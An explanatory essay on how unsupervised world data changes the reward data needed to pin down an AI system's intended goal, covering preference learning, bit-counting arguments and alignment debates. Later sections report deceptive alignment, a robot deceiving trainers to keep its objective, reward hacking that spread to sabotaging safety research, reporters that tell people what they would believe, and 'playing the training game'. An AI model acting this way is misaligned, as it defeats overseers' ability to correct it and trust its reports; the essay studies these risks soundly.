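# How Much Unsupervised World Data Reduces the Reward Data Needed to Pin Down Intended Goals

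## What it takes to pin down a goal

Machine learning systems learn from two kinds of data. *World data* consists of observations without any evaluation from the system's designers, such as text, images, video, or a record of what happened when a robot moved its arm. *Reward data* consists of signals about what the designers want, such as a score, a label, a demonstration picked out as good, or a person's judgment that one answer is better than another. The internet alone supplies trillions of words of world data, while reward data usually takes somebody's time to produce. The question is how far world data reduces the reward data a system needs to learn its *intended goal*, meaning what the designers want it to bring about, including in situations they never labelled.

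Large language models get most of their world data in *pretraining*, the first and usually the largest stage of training. In this stage, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and the result is a *base model*. Predicting text well takes a lot of knowledge about how the world works. The network's *world model* is whatever part of that knowledge it has absorbed in a form it can use for prediction.

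A base model does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which continued a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 with the right name, then produced text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, which was trained further from the same base model, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. The base model already contained the fact, and later training changed what the model did with it.

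### From comparisons to a reward

The best-known way of adding reward data is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train the base model on written examples until it follows instructions. People then make *preference comparisons*, judging which of two responses to a prompt is better, and developers fit a *reward model* to these judgments. The reward model is a second network, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. In an early demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and simulated robots to move without giving them the true reward.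 Instead, non-experts compared pairs of short clips of the agents' behavior, and their feedback covered less than 1% of it.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns comparisons into numbers. It gives every response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and sets the chance that a person prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1.1 gives the higher-scored response about a 75% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the judgments people gave as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one). Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because the formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 4.2 has no meaning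 by itself.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the ideal fit reproduces the true preference probabilities whenever some set of scores can express them. Their guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs that people compared. If no set of scores can express the preferences, the fit is the nearest Bradley–Terry approximation, with more weight on pairs that people compared more often.

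Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, is more pessimistic about the labels themselves. A vote that splits near 50–50 can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that is hard to notice, such as a fluent answer with a subtle falsehood. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small gap in quality. In Xing's model, the label reflects the real gap multiplied by the rater's attention. The number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows as 1 / (attention² × gap²), so a tenth of the attention requires a hundred times as many labels.

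Uneven attention from raters causes a different kind of error, which more labels do not fix. Xing constructs a case with three answers worth 2, 1 and 0, in which a majority picks the better answer in every pair. Raters attend far more closely to the pair of weaker answers than to the other pairs, so the fitted scores rank the second-best answer first.

### Candidate goals as hypotheses

Fitting a reward is a case of inferring a hypothesis from evidence, and Bayes' rule states it compactly. A *candidate goal* is any goal that would explain the reward data seen so far. For each one,

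weight after training ∝ weight before × probability of the reward data if this were the goal.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the rule to demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off. It treats each as a choice that a person made from some set of options, where the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

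World data contains no verdicts, so it can affect this formula in only two ways. First, it can change the starting weights. A learner trained on a lot of data about people may give "do what the user asked" far more weight than "write an even number of commas" before it sees any labels. Second, it can let the learner compute how well a goal fits the reward data. Suppose a doctor prefers treatment plan A to plan B. A learner needs medical knowledge to work out whether "protect the patient's health" predicts that choice, because the answer depends on what each plan would do to the patient. Jeon and colleagues make a similar point about the instruction "Do not go over the water", which gives a robot no information about rewards until it can connect the words to routes that cross water. They add that the full calculation is often intractable, so practical methods approximate it or keep only the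 best-fitting reward.

A real network's *inductive bias*, its preference among rules that fit the training data equally well, plays the part of the starting weights on goals, which the network does not store as an explicit list. The correspondence is exact for one common method, in which developers reward a language model for high scores and penalise it for drifting away from the model it started as. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best solution to this problem is the pretrained model's distribution over texts, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is a Bayesian update with the pretrained model as the prior. However, the prior is over texts, so deriving weights on goals from it requires a further argument.

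### An example with 1,024 goals

Suppose one of 1,024 equally likely candidate goals is the intended one. Identifying it takes 10 bits of information, since 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. An error-free yes/no comparison provides at most one bit, and it provides the full bit when half of the remaining candidates are consistent with each answer. Ten well-chosen comparisons are therefore enough.

Raters make mistakes. If each judgment is right 75% of the time, independently of the others, a comparison carries about 0.19 bits of information (1 − H(0.25), where H(0.25) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 25% of the time). The learner then needs at least about 53 comparisons.

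If world data moves half of all the weight onto the intended goal, only 1 bit is missing. One perfect comparison can supply it, provided that the intended goal gives one answer and all its rivals give the other. If each comparison instead rules out only half of the remaining rivals, the intended goal holds over 99% of the weight after seven comparisons. It would hold only one eighth if all 1,024 goals had started with equal weight.

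World data could also increase the information needed to pin down the goal. Suppose it lets the learner draw finer distinctions, splitting every candidate goal into 1,024 equally likely variants. There are now about a million candidates, and the learner needs 20 more bits to identify the one the designers meant.

| Situation | Weight on the intended goal at the start | Bits missing | Perfect comparisons, at least | Comparisons at 75% accuracy, at least about |
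|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 equal candidates | 1/1,024 | 10 | 10 | 53 |
| World data favours the intended goal | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| World data splits every candidate | 1/1,048,576 | 20 | 20 | 106 |
| A rival agrees on every case compared | any below 1 | varies | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The last row is the most important. If two goals predict the same answer on every comparison, each new label multiplies their weights by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can cross a rug or go around it. A person compares two routes to the same destination and picks the one that avoids the rug. The choice rules out every reward that favours walking on the rug, but it doesn't show whether reaching the destination is good, because both routes end there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep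 learning, makes the general point that the inference is "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data." Such cases call for a *disambiguating example*, a labelled case on which the two goals give different answers.

The figure of 53 also depends on raters making errors independently. If they all make the same mistake, such as rewarding confident errors, the goal "whatever raters approve of" predicts the labels better than the intended goal does. For a learner that assumes 75% accuracy, each label with this mistake triples that goal's weight relative to the intended goal, so collecting more of them makes the problem worse. Ten such labels multiply the relative weight by about 59,000.

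The main views on world data in effect predict different rows of the table. One view is that a good world model already contains the concepts in which people state their goals, so a few labels are enough to identify the right one. Another is that a better world model also represents more things the labels could be about, such as the rater's approval as well as the user's welfare, so there are more candidates to rule out. A third is that world data helps only when its structure is linked to the goal, a condition that theorems on unlabelled data make precise. Arithmetic cannot settle which view is right about real systems, but it does show that having more candidates is harmless by itself. If world data splits every goal into 1,024 variants and then puts half of all the weight on the intended variant, only one more bit is needed to identify it.

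### Where the question came from

Counting bits also brought the question to a wide audience. At the NIPS machine learning conference in 2016, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), unsupervised learning (learning from world data) was the bulk of the cake, learning from human labels was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) estimated that a reward gives a machine a few bits once in a while, a human label gives 10 to 10,000 bits per example, and predicting the missing parts of a video gives millions. In support, he cited Geoffrey Hinton's argument that a brain has about 10^14 connections and lives for about 10^9 seconds, so it needs something like 10^5 constraints per second, which only perception could provide. He also warned in his slides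 that the millions are "unreliable bits". By the time of a talk in Princeton, LeCun (2019) was calling learning from world data "self-supervised learning".

Newer estimates for language models support the same conclusion. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that pretraining provides no more than 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 bits per token for most of the run. A pass-or-fail reward at the end of a 10,000-token chain of reasoning provides at most one bit for the whole chain. According to the essay, these figures are upper limits, and the value of a bit depends on what it is about.

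*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses that last point to explain why reinforcement learning still works so fast, sometimes with visible gains in ten steps. The few bits that reinforcement learning provides are all about the task developers reward, while most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to that task. The essay also says that reinforcement learning can only move a model a short way, so pretraining has to bring it close first. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that the reward perfectly specifies what the developers want. That assumption is fair when the question is efficiency, but it removes the problem of choosing between candidate goals. Ten trillion tokens at 3 bits each provide 30 trillion bits about text, but in principle none of those bits has to help identify which of 1,024 goals the designers intended.

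A more exact version of the question also dates from 2016. In *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, an agent sees its reward on only a small part of its experience, but its designers judge its performance on all of that experience. Finn, Yu and colleagues offer the first practical algorithm for this with large neural networks in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and credit earlier discussion of the idea to Amodei and colleagues and to a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They gave simulated robots a reward in a few labelled environments and none in a wider, unlabelled set. For instance, a cheetah-like robot earned reward for jumping a 0.2-metre wall, then practised without reward on a 0.5-metre wall.

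The algorithm first trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) where rewards are available, and records its runs as examples of good behaviour. In the unlabelled environments, it then alternates between inferring a reward under which the recorded runs score higher than the robot's current attempts and training the robot on that reward. Without any extra reward data, success rates across a broad range of conditions rose from 56% to 79% for the cheetah, from 75% to 98% for a two-jointed arm, and from 69% to 92% for an arm that located its target from a camera image.

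Finn and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled environments come from the same distribution and share one reward function. Together, these assumptions guarantee that experience without reward labels is relevant to the goal. Researchers can't simply assume that internet text is relevant in the same way.

### Three meanings of "pinned down"

Researchers who report that some amount of data pins down a goal may mean any of three things. The least demanding is that the system behaves correctly on cases like those it trained on, which developers check with comparisons they held back from training. Pukdee and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. A harder standard is that the system behaves correctly after a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model trained on and those it later encounters. The hardest to establish is that the system's behaviour aims at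 the intended goal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which helped to set the research programme behind reward models, asked for agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", a phrase that could mean any of the three.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others. Two candidate goals can agree on every familiar case and differ after a shift, as the last row of the table implies. A system can also behave well after a shift while pursuing an unintended goal, if that goal and the intended one lead to the same behavior in the situations it happens to meet. A system with exactly the right goal may still act badly because it misjudges what its actions will do.

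A high success rate is weak evidence about which reward a system has learned. In a task from Finn and colleagues, a simulated robot had to steer around an obstacle to reach a target. The policy trained on an inferred reward succeeded 79% of the time, while a policy with access to the true reward in every environment succeeded 36% of the time. Finn and colleagues say the inferred reward gave the robot better guidance on the way to the target. The robot therefore performed better with a reward that differed from the one the designers wrote.

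Christiano gives a clearer example in an undated essay on Arbital, *Unsupervised learning and AI control*. If a system is trained on human-supplied labels to recognise which scenes contain humans, more capable versions should converge on what the labellers would say, including their mistakes. One might hope that a system that learned its concepts from world data would pick out the scenes that really contain humans, even when a labeller would get them wrong. The two systems would be almost impossible to tell apart on ordinary photographs. Christiano thought that if the concept were "good" or "what the user wants" instead, it was fairly clear what the label-trained system would do and quite unclear what the other would do. Many of the AI researchers he had talked to expected progress in unsupervised learning to remove much of the difficulty, for example by letting people state goals in plain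 language. He called that a very reasonable hypothesis, but he was not persuaded that it was much more likely than not and advised against building safety research on it.

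## The view that a good world model makes goals cheap to specify

Christiano thought it reasonable to expect that learning from world data would make goals easier to state, but did not think anyone had shown it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues for this expectation in detail in *Alignment By Default* (2020). His argument is that a system that predicts people well may already contain a usable concept of what they value, so reward data would only be needed to pick out that concept.

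The alternative is to describe human values from scratch, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had made that look hopeless. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he imagines an Outcome Pump, a machine that resets time until the future scores well on a function the user has written. If a user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from its centre, throwing her out of the building would satisfy the request. Adding a regret button, with a huge penalty for any future in which the user presses it, doesn't help, because a future in which a flaming beam crushes the user before they reach the button still scores very well. Yudkowsky accepted that some finite message could describe every judgment a person would make, but saw no reason to expect it to be short.

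### From predicting people to a concept of value

Wentworth starts with a simulation of every molecule in a group of humans, which would predict them perfectly but be little use for setting a goal. Their values are somewhere in the simulation, just as they are in the humans themselves, but nobody could say where. We would still need the *embedding*, a rule for reading the values off the state of the model.

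The same problem arises with trees, since a molecular simulation of a forest has no part that corresponds to the word "tree". But neural networks that learn from prediction often have a single neuron, or a direction in the activity of a few neurons, that responds when a tree is present. This happens across a fair variety of network designs and datasets.

Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary that keeps only the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in an oak makes no detectable difference on the other side of a field, because noise in the air hides its effect. A predictor with limited computing power does better if it stores the summary, so different learners should arrive at similar summaries. One reply to the essay notes that people and image networks both seem to have a concept of "tree" but not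 of "head or thumb but not any other body part".

Human values are a harder case. Wentworth argues that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple embedding of human values at about 70%. He later complained that nearly everyone had missed his distinction between human values and their *inputs*. He was confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other people rather than quantum fields, but much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the category "tree" does. If only the inputs are natural, world data provides the concepts for stating a goal, but reward data is still needed to determine how to trade one thing off against another.

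### What it costs to point at a concept

Suppose a model stores a million concepts, each equally likely to be the one its designers mean. As with a million candidate goals, identifying the right one takes about 20 bits, or at least 106 comparisons by raters who are right 75% of the time.

Now suppose the learner has no stored concepts, and the shortest program that describes the goal is one megabyte long. That is 8 million bits, or about 42 million comparisons of the same quality. The megabyte is an assumption, since nobody knows the real length, but even a one-kilobyte program would take 400 times as many bits as the pointer.

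A reader who reviewed Wentworth's essay wrote that, in general, the number of labels a learner needs depends on the length of the goal's description, given what the learner already knows about the process behind its observations. The reviewer was confident that somebody could make this rigorous, and added that the learner will always need some labels.

The 20-bit figure holds only if the intended concept is among the million. If designers have to assemble it from 50 stored concepts, naming the parts takes about 1,000 bits, and describing how they fit together takes more. The figure also assumes that the model stores the concept compactly. If the concept is present only in the way values are present in the molecular simulation, pointing to it could take as many bits as describing it from scratch.

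Finally, the intended concept has to start with more weight than its close rivals, or the reward data has to distinguish it from them. One rival is the everyday meaning of "human values". The commenter who gave the "head or thumb" example noted that a model trained on language will have formed this concept. Designers could try to invoke it just by using the words, but the commenter thought this probably wouldn't work, and expected a system that maximised the everyday concept to produce a lot of "performative displays of virtue" and little improvement in the world.

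### Noisy labels and a narrow window

Wentworth gave the second half of his argument much lower odds than the first. Any process for collecting data about what people want records something slightly different from what they want. A learner that fitted the data perfectly would learn the process, including the raters' mistakes.

He hoped the data would be too noisy for this to happen. A learner with a compact concept of human values could score well by using it, and might never discover that modelling the raters would score slightly better. This would require data accurate enough for the learner to pick out the concept, but too noisy to reveal how people collected it. Wentworth warned that this range of data quality "may not even exist".

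Mistakes that raters share could close this window. Suppose the intended concept starts with a thousand times the weight of its rival, "whatever raters approve of". As before, each label that reflects a shared mistake triples the rival's relative weight, so seven such labels put the rival ahead. If raters share a mistake on one comparison in a hundred, this happens after about 700 comparisons, well after the roughly 106 needed to select the intended concept. If they share one on every tenth comparison, the rival overtakes after about 70, before the intended concept has been selected, so there is no window.

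On these assumptions, a pointer that needs little reward data is valuable partly because it lets developers stop giving feedback early. But stopping early trades one risk for another. According to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), the main risk of shaping a system's desires with a lot of feedback is specification gaming, where the system satisfies the feedback without doing what its designers intended. With little feedback, the main risk is that the system's desires will depend on the order of early events and on how it extends its concepts to new situations.

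Wentworth gave this half a 10–20% chance of success if the simple embedding exists. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it exists gives 7–14%, which fits his overall estimate of about 10% in the short term. He guessed half that in the long term. He thought the most likely failure was deception, which needn't be deliberate. If developers try many training objectives and keep the systems that seem to work, they will favour systems that look right, whether or not they are.

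### Evidence from language models

By 2023, language models could answer ethical questions sensibly. Matthew Barnett argued that year, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that this should change minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Barnett agreed that MIRI's researchers had always expected advanced AI to understand people. But he said they had also expected it to be hard to produce a function that people could consult to find out how good an outcome is. Nate Soares of MIRI had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett thought GPT-4 was already doing this in text, with accuracy approaching an average person's.

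*Alignment is proven tractable* gives an example of such an unstated wish. A hypothetical child wants to know where to find the farm their dog went to. The language model correctly inferred that it should tell the child to ask their parents. Yudkowsky's genie would have needed a rule for this case and for all the similar ones.

This is good evidence that the concepts exist and that a short message can pick them out, at least for the kinds of situations people write about. Yudkowsky replied that he would want a superintelligence to have different goals, such as having a low impact on the world, or "corrigibility", which roughly means accepting correction and shutdown. He said these aren't part of everyday life and so aren't in the training data. Someone answered that people do write about them. Both can be right, because a model may know what people say about corrigibility without having a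 concept precise enough to settle new cases.

Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) offers evidence that the concepts are compact. The part added to turn a language model into a reward model is often very simple, sometimes just a linear layer. If such a small addition can turn the model's internal states into a usable score, those states must already contain most of what the score depends on. Millidge concludes that models learn values mostly as a by-product of learning to predict, since people discuss values constantly. He also argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. He therefore expects a system's ability to judge outcomes to carry over to new situations better than its ability to act in them, which is the claim in his title.

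That last step doesn't show which judgments will guide the system. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* disputes the comparison, arguing that neural networks' bias towards simple rules helps "acting smart" generalise more than it helps "acting aligned", and that the main obstacle isn't confusion about what supervisors want. Millidge himself doesn't fully understand how training would instil values in a system that acts partly from learned habits. He also expects that a powerful model optimising against a weaker reward model could find bad outputs that score well.

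In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith responds to a comparison Yudkowsky and Soares often make between AI training and natural selection, which favoured genetic fitness but produced people who use contraceptives. He argues that natural selection could not have aimed human motivations at genetic fitness, because humans had no concept of it until recently. A language model learns what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean early in training, so those concepts are available when later training shapes its motivations. He thinks this makes the concepts more likely to play a part in those motivations, though he still finds it plausible that the motivations will turn out to be strange.

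Carlsmith also questions how precise the goal has to be. A system that optimised the whole future without accepting correction would need almost exactly the right values. He would rather build systems that follow instructions safely, a goal he thinks tolerates more error. If a thousand of the million stored concepts were good enough, picking any one of them would take 10 bits rather than 20. However, he doesn't show that the acceptable set is this large, and he says designers still have to get behaviour right on the unfamiliar cases where a mistake would be catastrophic.

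### Selecting a character

Some researchers now state the conclusion more boldly than Wentworth did. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), Adrià Garriga-Alonso wrote that AI systems' alignment with their users' intentions "is basically happening", though he called himself only fairly convinced. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that he left his AI safety job the next month because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The Transformer article argues against such confidence.

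Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) applies this argument to the orthogonality thesis, philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. The essay accepts the thesis in the abstract but calls it misleading for the systems that companies are building. In Bayesian terms, a possible goal can still have a very low probability after training on human text.

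A more specific version of this view is about characters rather than concepts. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026), a network that predicts text learns to simulate the people and fictional characters who appear in it, and later training refines one of these characters, the assistant, without fundamentally changing it. This idea resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which later training mostly brings out what the network learned in pretraining.

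If this is right, a few labels about one trait carry information about many others, because traits tend to occur together in characters. A few labels can therefore be enough to select a good character or a bad one. Anthropic found that teaching Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research. The proposed explanation is that the training gave more weight to characters who cheat, and such characters tend to be malicious in other ways. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

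Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but not confident that it's the whole explanation. Training after pretraining might give a network goals separate from those of any character. Developers also use much more of this training than they used to, which could weaken the influence of the characters learned in pretraining.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) accepts the model for the sake of argument, including the claim that developers can easily select "helpful" and "harmless". Its author, Bostock, doubts that there is a simple natural abstraction of the good, and points out that no base model has been trained on text written by a real superintelligence. A system that became superintelligent would have to extrapolate, and training on programming and mathematics would push that extrapolation in a different direction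 than human reflection would. One reply is that traits strengthened early in training should mostly persist as the system grows more capable. If so, the system wouldn't need an example of a good superintelligence, but developers would still have to select the right traits early on.

Developers can also try to change the starting weights by editing the pretraining text. *Synthetic persona pretraining* (2026) pairs problematic passages in that text with moral commentary. In preliminary results with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this helped the final model handle safety scenarios that its later training had not covered. But the commentary contains the designers' evaluation of the passages, so it is closer to reward data supplied early than to world data.

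### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

The standard objection to this view is that knowing what people value doesn't make a system act on it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI summarized the objection as "The genie knows, but doesn't care" in an essay that Barnett quotes. Bensinger imagines programmers writing the goal of an early AI that later becomes superintelligent. By then it understands exactly what they meant, but it still acts on what they wrote, including their mistakes. Similarly, people can learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable and still use contraceptives.

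Defenders of this view can accept this, because their claim is about how much information it takes to select a goal. Bensinger's programmers had to write the goal before the system understood anything, whereas a pretrained model already has an understanding that later training can use. A commenter on Barnett's essay summarized his position as a program with the instruction "now call GPT and ask it what's good", which would take very few bits. Barnett called the exchange containing this summary reasonably accurate.

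Another commenter replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what's good is also very short. The defenders answered that a stranger on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model can apply its concept of value using the same world model that it uses to plan. That is a real advantage, but the commenter did identify a gap, because a short instruction that refers to human values is useful only if something makes the system act on the answer.

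Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictive model. He thought that instilling preferences was shaky, and more dangerous for something as complex as human values than for a single bit. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but he finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour generalises, as a person's would. Another participant asked what anyone knows about these models' inner workings that would let them distinguish predicting from preferring.

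Vojta Kovarik, also replying to Barnett, avoids that question. He accepts that current models care about people's preferences and asks whether powerful models will do so robustly. They would have to put no weight on other aims (such as accurate prediction), generalise to what people want rather than what they approve of, and still care about people's preferences under much stronger optimisation.

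The 20-bit figure is the least information an ideal learner would need, so it establishes none of this. Training may need far more to tie a network's choices to a concept it previously used only for prediction. The figure also does not show which concept the labels will select. If a model also stores the concept "what the grader will reward", specifying that concept takes about 20 bits too, and a system that acts on it is reward-seeking.

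## The view that a good world model multiplies the goals that fit

A learner can confuse the intended goal only with goals it can represent. A game-playing agent that can represent only walls, coins and lava might learn "reach the right-hand wall" when its designers meant "get the coin". It can't learn "convince whoever keeps score that I got the coin", because it has no concept of a scorekeeper. A model trained on internet text can represent raters, graders, reward models and how companies train language models. Reward data that fits "do what the designers want" then also fits "do what the grader scores highly" and "appear to do what the designers want". On this view, these candidates are harder to rule out than crude ones like "reach the right-hand wall".

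### A coin at the end of the level

Crude confusions between goals are easy to produce. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, the agent reached it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

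A success rate can hide the problem, because an agent that runs right will reach some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a rerun in which the agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

A few disambiguating examples helped a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000), the agent ran past it much less often, and more randomness helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. Some wrong goals take more varied training data to correct. In a maze game where the cheese always lay in the top right corner, agents kept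 using the corner as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the trials they counted. The rewards didn't favour colour over shape, so the preference came from the agent's inductive bias. In CoinRun, two parts of the same agent learned different wrong goals. The part that estimated future reward gave its highest estimates beside the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the part that chose moves took the agent straight through it all 114 times.

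None of these agents had pretraining, so the experiments show that goals can be ambiguous without a rich world model. A model that knew what coins are usually for in games might have guessed the intended goal from the start. CoinRun offers this view a contrast, because its designers could separate the coin from the wall, but designers can't separate rewards from the grader that issues them.

### Taking in a goal or modelling it

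*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Training selects these systems for their outputs, not directly for their objectives. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that training rewards light. A system whose objective is to press the button and a system whose objective is light will both press it as often as they can. The delay before each reward is enough to show that the reward depends on the lamp, but training can't favor either system because they behave identically. Data can therefore contain enough information to identify a goal without training the system to pursue it.

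Hubinger and colleagues expect a system with enough varied training to acquire information about the training goal. Training might *internalise* the goal by adjusting the system's own objective until the two match. Alternatively, the system might *model* the goal as a fact about its situation, much as a student knows a marking scheme. Its objective could then point to that model, so that the system pursues whatever goal the model represents. Or it could have an unrelated objective and use the model only to keep its scores up, which they call *deceptive alignment*.

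If a system internalises a complicated goal, its objective has to contain the whole description of that goal. The objective can be shorter if the system instead models the goal, because it can then fill in parts of the description from its surroundings. Wentworth hoped for this reduction, but a deceptive system gets it too, since it relies on the same model.

Hubinger and colleagues give an example of why a system might deceive its trainers. A robot on a small grid has the objective of reaching corner B as often as possible over five rounds, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. The trainers can change its objective only after the first two rounds. If the robot heads for B in the first round, they change its objective and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the other three.

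The robot needs to know how training works, to care about later rounds, and to expect training to end. World data can supply the knowledge, but the source of the long-term objective is less obvious. Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis speculative and don't claim to know when training would produce such an objective. They add that deception takes extra computation, which would make it less likely if training favoured fast systems.

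### Predicting what a person would believe

Even a simple goal like answering questions truthfully has a competing goal that refers to people. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A second network, the *reporter*, reads the first network's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People label its answers in cases simple enough for them to be sure.

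Two different reporters would match all these labels. A *direct translator* reports the predictor's estimate of the diamond's location. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. They disagree when a thief hides the theft from the camera so well that no viewer could tell, which is when the owners most need the truth.

The natural remedy, collecting labels that the human simulator would get wrong, removes only one rival at a time, and a learner with a good enough model of people can represent the next one. For example, somebody could tamper with the camera and then label the result, knowing things an onlooker would miss. These labels rule out a reporter that imitates ordinary onlookers, but not one that imitates a very thorough onlooker who checks every software weakness a person could think of. If AI assistants help people to understand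 subtler tampering, a reporter can imitate a person with that help.

Christiano and colleagues ask whether a preference for simple reporters would select the translator over the human simulator. It would do so only while the predictor's concepts are close enough to human ones. The human simulator needs a complete model of how people interpret what they see, but that model has a fixed size. The translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, but the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts move away from ours, until the human simulator is the simpler reporter. If the predictor represents the vault as atoms or fields, for example, even "a person is in the room" takes a long definition.

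In this argument, a better world model shifts weight towards the wrong goal, which is a more serious problem than adding candidate goals. The argument depends on how foreign the predictor's concepts become. If Wentworth is right that different learners arrive at similar summaries of the world, the dictionary for translating between the predictor's concepts and ours may stay short. But Christiano and colleagues think large language models may already do some of their reasoning in ways that have no short explanation.

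They have more hope for a penalty on computing time, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. Other penalties have simple loopholes. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the state as a random number to pick one of the situations consistent with the video.

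These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely that case is. They show that training could produce the human simulator, but say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find.

### Training that rewards playing to the rater

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, makes the stronger claim that training would favour a goal based on the grader. In her scenario, a company trains a model called Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate people using a computer, and then to earn rewards on a wide range of tasks, many of them judged by people. By the end, Alex knows that it is a model in training, and it understands its raters at least as well as an English student understands how a professor's politics affect grades. Cotra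 calls this *situational awareness*. She doubts that the company could prevent it without losing much of Alex's value, since a model that can do machine learning research has to know how training works.

Raters make systematic mistakes, and Alex can predict some of them. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding that the Earth goes round the Sun than by reporting it. A model that aims for reward does better than an honest one whenever raters are predictably wrong, and equally well when they are right. Cotra calls aiming for reward "playing the training game".

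More careful raters don't obviously change this. The *Appendices* to her essay describe a scheme in which Alex talks to third-graders while sixth-graders judge its honesty, then talks to sixth-graders while ninth-graders judge, and so on. The company hopes Alex will learn to always be honest, in case someone better informed is checking. But Alex would know that the company eventually runs out of better judges, and could say whatever the best available judges would rate as honest.

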